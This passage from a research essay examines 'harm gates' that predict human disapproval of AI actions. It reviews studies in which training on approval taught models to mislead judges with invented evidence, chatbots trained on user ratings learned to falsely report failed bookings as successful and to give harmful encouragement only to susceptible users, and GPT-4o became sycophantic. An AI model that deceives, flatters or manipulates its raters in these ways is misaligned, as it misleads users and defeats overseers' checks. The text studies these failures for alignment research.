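The theorem also assumes that the policy that looks best is not the best one, and it gives no estimate of how often this happens. It leaves out anything the system tells the judge about its own work, because observations in the model depend only on events.

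Later work identifies other ways a judge's beliefs can be wrong. *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues consider only value within the interaction, but a user may be harmed later by acting on bad advice. A judge can therefore see the whole conversation and still mispredict its consequences. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found in a human study that people's beliefs about what an AI agent can do significantly affect which behaviour they prefer, and that simple interventions shift those beliefs. Two judges who see the same events might give different labels because one believes the agent is more capable.

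### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In 2024 two research teams tested whether training AI systems on human approval leads them to mislead the people giving it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program that solved a problem.

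The researchers then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct, without telling them whether each came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes for each program. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts. For the question task, the team used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies.

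| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Training made judges accept wrong outputs much more often, which is the counterpart of missing a harm. The models had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the few tests people wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazy.

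Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model in training received a passage cut so short that, in 86 to 88% of cases, it lacked the information needed to settle the question. In those cases, the model could raise its reward only by being persuasive.

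Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer language model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern was therefore due partly to the older setup and partly to the missing passages.

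Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges. They found milder cuts in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model to read in full. Wen's team told them that the limits were deliberate, because real judges also lack the time to read everything, but the original paper did not mention the limits.

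The people in Wen's study accepted more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that training can make errors more convincing. The critique makes it poor evidence that standard training usually does this. The result applies best to cases where the reward doesn't reflect the information needed to judge an answer, such as when residents who can't taste lead label a water plan.

### Training on simulated users

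In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They chose four kinds of conversation in which harmful conduct could earn good ratings: help with bookings, talk about personal problems, advice on risky choices and political questions. The main chatbot had received safety training and behaved well in almost all of them at the start.

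In the booking conversations, the attempt to book failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to falsely claim that the booking had succeeded, which changes what the user believes about the outcome, or to talk the user out of the trip, which changes what they want.

The harmful conduct could also be selective. In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers made only some users rate harmful encouragement highly. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. An inspector who read a random sample of conversations would have found little wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also detected no difference in this model.

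The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then more often steered users away from booking, which the second model did not flag as harmful.

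All the users were simulated, and they gave the kind of faulty feedback that the researchers wanted to study. The researchers call the conversations about risky choices unrealistic, but argue that this matters less given the 2% result, since a few such users would be enough. They also cited Wen's human study as support, but that study is now weaker evidence. Carroll, who co-wrote both the simulation paper and the later critique, still considers it clearly true, as do his co-authors, that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead. They say this has happened in practice with feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback by paid raters.

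The models in both experiments are small and old by 2026 standards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) instead changes what a model believes about its grader. Some versions of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. A version from early in reinforcement learning was about equally honest under both beliefs. A version from late in training broke promises and falsified reports much more when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. This suggests that training can tie a model's honesty more closely to what it thinks the grader rewards, though the comparison covers only two tasks.

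### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

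Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Its other tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company trusted the users' ratings and launched the update on 24 and 25 April, which it now calls the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

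A harm gate based on those early ratings would have let the update through. As with the sycophantic advice in earlier experiments, users could read every word and still approved. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not an experiment. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it didn't report what would have happened without the new reward. The episode also partly supports human judgement, because the expert testers had noticed something before the launch, and users' reactions were among the signals OpenAI watched in the days before it withdrew the update.

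### When the standards move

Flattery and false reports change what people believe about an action. Other actions change how people judge it even when their beliefs are correct. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this with a reward function that depends on θ, a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ.

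In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob would hate the idea, and showing him the material costs the system 100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further dose at 100. The system's best choice depends on which Bob does the scoring:

- **Bob as he is at each moment:** Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). After more than two steps, converting Bob pays, because the later gains exceed the first loss.
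- **Bob as he was at the start:** Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, it goes on supplying him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

A disapproval predictor has to use one of these too. If the designer keeps retraining it on new labels, the agent can benefit from plans that make residents more tolerant. If the designer keeps the old labels, the gate will not account for residents who later learn to care about lead. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that wide use of systems fixed on past preferences could slow change in a society's values.

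Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Each either permits some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many cases. We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate, because a story about welcome education can have exactly the same structure as the story about Bob.

There is some evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots change people's values a little, at least for a short time. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise someone facing a real dilemma. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The others read a fixed text written by AI. Those who had chatted then put more weight on personal interests such as achievement, relative to duties and concern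 for others. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but it had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

An effect that short will barely change a town's standards, but it could affect the labels people give right after talking to the system they are judging. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgements had an effect for two weeks, while neutral chats had none. Neither result shows that chatbots make people more tolerant of harm.

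*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit such influence directly. It compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed under a baseline, and caps both the total difference and the change in any single step. This would allow people to change their minds gradually. But someone has to choose the baseline and measure preferences that would have developed in a world that never existed. The comparison test for harm has the same problem.

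### Modelling what the judge can see

If the designer knows what the judges saw, the system can take that into account when interpreting their verdicts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp on video. A designer who knows that people believed they were seeing a grasp can credit their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

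Lang's earlier team tried this on four versions of the software example. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while a method that accounted for the judge's limited view found it in three. The researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

Luck plays a part because different values can produce identical verdicts. Suppose residents who see clear water always put the chance of lead at 1%. If they value clean water at 0 and leaded water at −10, they value clear water at −0.1. A resident who doesn't mind lead, and values both clean and leaded water at −0.1, would give the same answer. As long as nothing the residents observe separates the two kinds of water, collecting more answers can't show whether they mind lead.

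Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the judge's beliefs across all observations vary enough to separate every feature that matters. They suggest using large AI models to represent those beliefs, since nobody can write them all down, but they have not tested this. Even then, the designer needs to know where the judges' beliefs are wrong, which in the case of lead requires a source of information other than the residents.

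### Giving the judges more information

In the replication by Chandna and colleagues, supplying the missing text made a large difference. That text already existed, and someone only had to pass it on. Li and colleagues automate this step. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the full record of an agent's actions and points out any deception. A verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for those it confirms. In role-playing tasks with small models, this reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative they tried.

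Their guarantee holds even if the verifier makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes are too small to make a false accusation score better than a true one and the penalty exceeds whatever the agent gains by deceiving. These conditions don't help much with plan B, because its full record contains no false statements and no lead readings. The monitor has nothing to expose unless it already has the information that the waterworks should test. A designer who knows this could require a monthly test in every plan, and plan A would no longer score worse than a plan that avoids bad news. But that rule would come from someone's knowledge of lead, not from the predictor.

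### Judging plans before they take effect

The designer could also ask residents to read both plans and say which they consider harmful before the waterworks carries out either one. The agent could then gain nothing from what residents fail to discover later, or from changing residents' standards while it carries out a plan. Many residents would probably object to a plan that includes "never test for lead", which would reverse the ranking of plans A and B.

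An early verdict depends on the description, which may omit testing, and on the judges' ability to foresee consequences. *RLHS* addresses this weakness with simulated hindsight, in which judges learn of likely consequences before they give feedback. The simulation has to predict those consequences correctly. If it left out lead, plan B would look harmless.

Judging a plan early also ties the judgement to the standards people held at the time. For a long-running plan, the town would have to ask people again, and by then the plan may already have influenced their answers.

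## When the prevailing norm is mistaken or unjust

Judges can know every relevant fact about an action, be free of manipulation, and still judge it by a bad standard. A prevailing norm is a standard of acceptable conduct that most of a population now holds or enforces. A harm gate that learns from a population's judgements also learns its norms. It will therefore block harmless acts that most people condemn, and permit harm to people whose injuries most people discount.

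### Sixty years of one survey question

When Gallup first asked Americans in 1958 whether they approved of marriages between Black and white people, 4% said they did. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) tracks the answers over the next six decades. Suppose an assistant that arranges weddings has a harm gate with a threshold of 0.2, and its designer trains the predictor on these answers, counting everyone who did not approve as an objector. The table shows how the gate responds when a Black woman and a white man ask to book a wedding.

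| Year | Judges | Approve | Do not approve | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | All adults | 4% | 96% | Blocks |
| 1968 | All adults | 20% | 80% | Blocks |
| 1968 | Non-white adults | 56% | 44% | Blocks |
| 1991 | Adults under 30 | 64% | 36% | Blocks |
| 1997 | All adults | 64% | 36% | Blocks |
| 2011 | Adults of 50 and over | 78% | 22% | Blocks |
| 2021 | All adults | 94% | 6% | Permits |

Approval among all adults passed 80% in 2011, so a gate that followed the whole population would have begun to accept the couple only then, 44 years after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide in *Loving v. Virginia*. Choosing more sympathetic judges would not always have helped, since a gate that learned only from non-white adults in 1968 or from young adults in 1991 would also have refused the couple.

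The outcome can also depend on how a designer counts people with no opinion. In a 2007 Gallup poll, 77% approved and 17% disapproved. A designer who counted only the 17% would have let the wedding go ahead that year, while one who also counted people with no opinion would still have blocked it.

Gallup asked about approval, whereas J is the answer to a question about harm. Some people who disapproved may have accepted that the wedding hurt nobody, so a predictor of J would probably have returned less than 0.96 in 1958, though nobody knows how much less. But people who condemn an act often also say that it does harm. Virginia, for example, defended its ban in court partly by claiming that mixed marriages were hard on families.

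The later polls don't prove that the earlier majority was wrong either, because the 94% in 2021 is also a prevailing norm. A better argument compares people's interests. On Feinberg's account, a stranger who dislikes the marriage is like a disappointed football fan, who wants something badly but has no stake in it. The couple have a stake because they have an interest in marrying and raising a family.

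Disapproval can itself cause harm. Richard and Mildred Loving married in Washington, DC, in 1958. A few weeks later, police arrested them in Virginia, which banned interracial marriage, and a judge suspended their one-year prison sentences on condition that they left the state for 25 years. If H includes injuries that other people inflict in response to an act, a hostile public can make any act "harmful" by punishing it. An assistant that booked the Lovings' wedding could then count as having harmed them, because the wedding exposed them to punishment. Warning them about the law would have protected their interests better than refusing to book the wedding.

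The refusal would also have been harmful, because it would have left the couple worse off than if the assistant had booked the wedding. A harm gate usually scores only the proposed action and not the harm of declining it. Even if the designer had asked about the refusal, most Americans in 1958 would presumably have found nothing wrong with it. The same norm therefore produced both a false alarm about the wedding and a missed harm in the refusal.

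### Injuries that the majority discounts

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) gives the current example of discrimination against Roma people, which is common in much of Europe. In some areas, most people hold anti-Roma views. Suppose a landlord in such an area has an AI agent choose tenants, and the agent proposes to reject every Roma applicant. The families would lose a chance at a home, but most local people judging the proposal might see no harm in it.

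The landlord's neighbours may know exactly what the families lose and still give it little weight, unlike the townspeople, who approved less pumping at night without thinking of the homes on the hill. Suppose judges call an action harmful when the victims' loss, multiplied by the weight the judges give those victims, exceeds 3. If they give their own group a weight of 1 and Roma families a weight of 0.2, they object to a loss of 10 for their own group but not for Roma families, where it counts as only 2. Correcting a judge who thought the families' loss was 6 would raise the total from 1.2 to 2, which is still below 3.

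When a norm gives some people's losses too little weight, more information changes the verdict only if it changes that weight. This error is part of the gap between harm and informed judgement in the earlier breakdown of the distance between harm and q(x). Selection also makes the error worse, because a search for profitable plans with low q(x) will tend to find plans that harm the people whose losses raise q(x) least.

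### When people misjudge each other's opinions

In both examples, most people really hold the view that the predictor learns. A norm can also survive after most people have privately stopped believing in it, because they wrongly think that most others still believe in it and so keep quiet or follow the norm anyway. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether men in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final say, misjudged other men's support for women working. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in groups of 30 from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the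 room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figures for their group. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among the men who saw no figures, 23% chose the service. Seeing the figures raised that share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

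Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. About 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives, and about 6% had had an interview, compared with 1%. The study was too small to detect a change in how many had started work. These figures rely on the husbands' reports, and about a quarter of the original sample dropped out before the follow-up.

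In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and, for 20% more pay, interviewing them in shopping malls. Only 18% chose the malls. Telling women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working raised the share choosing malls by 15 percentage points.

The national survey covered about 1,500 men, and 92% of them underestimated how many of the others agreed. Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether men were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some men received a list of policies and reported only how many they supported, so nobody could tell which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the item on women's work gave an estimate of 80% support, close to the 82% who agreed openly. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students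 at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family. People may therefore privately support women's right to work while having doubts about its consequences.

For an AI system that helps women find jobs, the designer's choice of data would determine whether a gate with a disapproval threshold of 0.2 permits an application for a job outside the home. In anonymous private opinions from Riyadh, at most 13% object, so the gate permits it. If the designer instead asks each man what his neighbours think, and the average answer is that 30% would object, the gate blocks it. Data on behaviour would be even more misleading. Only 4% of the men in the national sample had a wife working outside the home, and a model could easily predict overwhelming disapproval from that figure.

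The United States had a similar gap. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study finding that most white Americans in 1968 substantially overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. Still, only 17% of white adults told Gallup's interviewers that year that they approved of interracial marriage. Pluralistic ignorance may have made the norm look stronger than it was, but a real majority was behind it.

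### Delphi and its critics

In October 2021 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a model that anyone could ask for moral judgements (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). They had trained it on 1.7 million human judgements on everyday situations, many drawn from online forums and an advice column. It rated killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, but not killing one to please your child. Human raters accepted 92.1% of its answers, compared with 83.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3 with carefully designed prompts and 52.3% for GPT-3 without special preparation.

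Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors to the website easily drew worse answers from Delphi, including racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and that a disclaimer appeared within days. In a 2022 revision of the paper, Jiang and colleagues also list failures. Delphi labeled genocide wrong, but "okay" if it creates jobs. It labeled torturing a cat in secret cruel, but acceptable "if others don't see it".

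Hardly any judge would agree with those answers, so they fail to predict J. A mistaken norm is harder to detect because raters may share it. In 1958, raters would have marked "it's wrong" as a correct answer about an interracial wedding.

Finding errors of that kind required a standard from outside the data, so the team used the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to produce about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of all the statements, 6.1% of those about poor, homeless and other socio-economic groups, and none of those about gender or sexual orientation.

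Some of those disagreements may have described the world as it is. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate of disagreement fell to 0.19%. They also had people correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and trained a new version on the results. The new version's rate was 0.68% with the original wording and 0.14% with "should".

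Talat and colleagues object to building models that output moral verdicts at all. They argue that such a model is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend. In their example, averaging people's guesses works for the weight of an ox because someone can check the weight. In their view, moral questions have no such answer, and the average usually reflects the majority or the status quo. Norms about slavery and homosexuality changed because people argued against them. Talat and colleagues use the phrase "populism without democracy" for a model that turns existing answers into verdicts without giving anyone a way to argue back.

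In reply, the Delphi team compare their model to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions in many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that Delphi describes what people think, and that treating its answers as correct requires a further argument, which they don't offer. They oppose using it for real decisions. They also reject the claim that conflicting judgements make a poor starting point, arguing that moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

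Comparing Delphi to a survey is a fair defence of it as research, although the first version of the paper weakened that defence by crediting Delphi with "strong moral reasoning capabilities". The comparison doesn't justify a harm gate, because the World Values Survey publishes a percentage and leaves readers to decide what to do about it, while a gate acts on predicted disapproval by refusing the wedding request.

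The disagreement about averaging depends partly on whether moral questions have true answers. The Delphi team take no side, but they suggest that, if such answers exist, averaging many judgements could approach them, much as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging can't remove an error that people share, such as most Americans' disapproval of interracial marriage in 1958.

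Jiang and colleagues accept that a model of crowd judgements inherits the crowd's prejudices. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for principles in the considered judgements of many people. He later held that moral theory must "work from both ends", so that general principles of justice also correct the judgements. Talat and colleagues complained that the original work by Jiang and colleagues represented almost only computer scientists. The philosopher Regina Rini co-wrote the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

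### Whose norms a model reproduces

Two of Delphi's authors, Maarten Sap and Yejin Choi, had already studied how raters' standards can disadvantage a minority. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), which they wrote with colleagues, examined datasets of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American. When the researchers told raters about a tweet's likely dialect, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Part of the problem was therefore that raters didn't know how the dialect's speakers use certain words, and giving them information can correct this.

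Later language models produced little openly hostile text, but they were still biased. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more often chose to convict them in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback improved what the models said about Black people when a question mentioned race, but it did not remove the prejudice about dialect. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the figures may not hold for current models.

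Models can also apply one country's norms in another. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers with international surveys of values. By default, the answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country brought the newer models closer to local opinion in 71 to 81% of countries. Delphi similarly labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean and offensive.

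These results make it doubtful that a gate built on a general language model follows the prevailing norm where people use it. Following the local norm would not necessarily be better. An assistant in Riyadh that imitated American opinion would help women apply for jobs, while one that accurately learned what local men believe about their neighbours' views might refuse.

### Teaching a norm back to the people who hold it

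American opinion on interracial marriage changed over six decades, and the change might have taken longer if most people had learned what was acceptable from systems trained on the opinions of 1958. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a feedback loop of this kind, in which AI systems learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people, and then learn from the people they have influenced. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade.

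In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person regularly receives fresh but noisy evidence about it. The AI system pools everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which each person combines with their own evidence. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI system then learns from the resulting beliefs and repeats the error.

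Two numbers describe how much each side trusts the other. If the AI system's trust in people, λ₁, is 0.1, it treats a person's report as containing a tenth of the evidence the person claims. People's trust in the AI system is λ₂. One unit of confidence that goes from people to the AI system and back returns multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Everyone's estimate converges on the truth if this product is at most 1, but the group is certain to settle on a false value if it is greater than 1. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, and 50 trips around the loop multiply the weight of the earliest evidence by about 14,000. New evidence gets only its ordinary weight, so it can no longer change the result. With a product of 0.9, the earliest evidence keeps about half a percent of its weight after 50 trips.

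The condition looks easy to meet in a large population, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. They also mention that fact-checking and sources of knowledge independent of people could counteract the feedback loop. The model assumes that people's own evidence is right on average. If people start with a shared prejudice against certain marriages, they can agree on a false answer even without the loop, and the loop will make them surer of it.

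The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four topics they tested, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one extreme. Simulated people may converge more readily than real people do.

For evidence from real use, they analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the feedback loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should turn downwards when a new version trained on newer human data replaces the old one. It did on all three dates they could test.

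Other results were less clear. Over the whole period, the diversity of these ideas fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. People might discuss fewer subjects with a new version without changing their beliefs, so the data can't show that anyone adopted a norm from the model, let alone a false one.

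For harm gates, the mathematical model is more useful than the WildChat data because it identifies the mistake that creates the danger. The mistake is retraining a predictor on judgements that the gate has influenced, which counts the old norm again as if it were new evidence. The Saudi experiment suggests publishing what people privately think as a remedy, which requires no moral theory. Men who learned that their neighbours supported women working changed their plans within minutes.

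### People and animals who cannot answer

Unlike the Roma families, the people who will live in a town eighty years from now can't be surveyed about a plan to drain its groundwater today. Their losses affect q(x) only as far as current residents, who benefit from the cheap water, care about them. The gate blocks the plan if 70% of current residents would object on their descendants' behalf, but passes it if only 10% would, however severe the future shortage.

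Harm to future people is also a problem for the comparison test. Parfit observed in *Reasons and Persons* that a large policy can change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. If the people who inherit the dry wells would not otherwise have existed, the policy has not made them worse off than they would have been. Many philosophers still think the policy wrongs someone or makes the future worse. To count the shortage as harm, a designer therefore needs a wider account of harm than the comparison test.

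Animals will never be able to say whether they disapprove of how people treat them, so predicted disapproval reflects harm to them only when people object. If fish have interests, a waterworks that kills the fish in a river harms them, but residents can't tell that from the taste of the water. Most people object to cruelty to pets, so a predictor will catch much of it. It will catch much less of the harm in ordinary farming, because most people eat meat and take the methods for granted. *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert et al., 2022) reports that language models and image datasets reproduce this difference between pets and farm animals.

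Adding more judges still leaves out future residents and the fish. A designer could appoint someone to speak for either group, but would then have to decide how much that person's answer should count, and no survey of present residents can settle that fairly.

### The case for following the norm anyway

None of this shows that an AI system should set public disapproval aside whenever its own assessment differs. Many norms preserve knowledge that the people who follow them can't explain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, grating, washing and resting bitter cassava before they cook it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste but leave some of the cyanide, which can take years to cause visible illness. A newcomer who skipped the other steps would notice no harm at first. The norm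 guards against the kind of hidden poisoning that people's judgement missed in the lead example.

The historical examples were also chosen in hindsight, which makes it easy to pick cases where the reformers were right. Educated opinion has been wrong too. In 1924, Virginia passed the law against interracial marriage under which the Lovings were later convicted, with support from eugenicists who claimed scientific authority. That same year, it authorised the forced sterilisation of people whom officials judged unfit. An AI system that preferred expert opinion to ordinary people's objections might have recommended both laws.

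Even a fairly accurate AI system could do more damage by overriding the public than by following it. Suppose the public condemns 1,000 kinds of action, of which 950 are harmful and 50 are harmless. The system correctly disputes 90% of the mistaken condemnations and wrongly disputes 10% of the sound ones. It would then approve 45 harmless kinds of action and 95 harmful ones, so it would be right in only 32% of the cases where it disagreed with the public. To approve as many harmless kinds as harmful ones, it would have to wrongly dispute just under 5% of the sound condemnations. A widely used model would also repeat its mistakes across many users, so they would affect far more people than one person's mistakes do.

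Legitimacy is a separate concern, because an AI system could be right about an action and still have no authority to impose its view. Jiang and colleagues cite legitimacy as a reason for learning from the public. People disagree on general moral principles, and choosing some for everyone is not "an appropriate social role for scientists alone". The same applies to a company whose assistant serves hundreds of millions of people who did not choose its moral views and cannot vote to change them.

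These are good reasons against letting a system act on its private moral opinion, but they support the 1958 gate much less. Allowing the wedding imposes nothing on people who disapprove of it, and the couple understood their own interests better than the poll's respondents did. Local knowledge is a better reason for caution when an act affects other people or has consequences that its participants can't foresee, as with poorly prepared cassava. A system can also do something other than obey or defy the norm, such as giving the couple the facts about the law or referring a disputed case to a person who is accountable for the decision.

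### Fair principles and social roles

The philosopher Iason Gabriel tries to avoid both majority rule and rule by the designer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than look for the true morality and build it into machines. He discusses three ways to find such principles, which have different implications for the wedding.

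One approach is to look for values that people with different outlooks already share, and human rights are a candidate. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives adults the right to marry without any limitation due to race. A gate that put this right above predicted disapproval would have accepted an interracial couple ten years before Gallup first polled Americans on interracial marriage. But most Americans did not accept such marriages, so the declaration overstated how widely they shared the value.

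Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Someone who might be either partner in a mixed couple has a strong reason to reject a ban on mixed marriages. But the veil hides only who people are, so someone who sincerely believes that such marriages harm everyone could still support the ban.

The last approach is to combine people's actual views through voting or a similar procedure. Given public opinion in 1958, any method that gave each adult an equal say on this question would probably have produced a decision against the couple, unless it also protected individual rights.

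Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy people's preferences. They want systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and they want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate those standards. A designer would then ask the judges "should a booking service turn this couple away?" instead of "do you approve of this marriage?" Some people who disapprove of the marriage might still say that the service should not turn the couple away, just as they would expect a clerk to process a form they disliked.

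That would have helped in Washington, DC, where the marriage was legal. In Virginia the law required clerks to refuse, so a role standard copied from existing practice would have given the opposite answer there. A better answer in Virginia would have depended on the stakeholders negotiating on fair terms, with the couple's interests counting fully. Nobody held such a negotiation in 1958, and predicting its outcome means predicting what people would accept under conditions they have never faced.

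The Lovings challenged Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in court. The state had to give its reasons, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck the ban down when only about one American in five approved of such marriages. The legitimacy that defenders of prevailing norms appeal to therefore did not depend on public opinion alone, since the same political system gave an unpopular couple a way to contest the norm, which Talat and colleagues call a right to contestation. A harm gate offers this right only if its designer tells people why the system refused them and gives someone the authority to reverse the decision.

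## Predicting what informed people would say

The Supreme Court heard arguments from both sides before it ruled on the Lovings' marriage, while Gallup's respondents answered on the spot. A designer could gain some of the benefit of hearing arguments by having a harm gate predict informed judgement. The gate would then act on q*(x) instead of q(x), where q*(x) estimates P(J* = 1 | x), the probability that informed judges would call x harmful.

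### Harm as what informed people would disapprove of

Some philosophers define right and wrong in terms of informed judgement, rather than treating it only as a good guide. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His observer knows every non-ethical fact, can vividly imagine how things feel to everyone affected, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary person. Firth's definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were wrong, so the facts have to be non-ethical. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that the theory explains how people can really disagree about morals, since on Firth's view they are making opposite claims about the same imaginary reaction.

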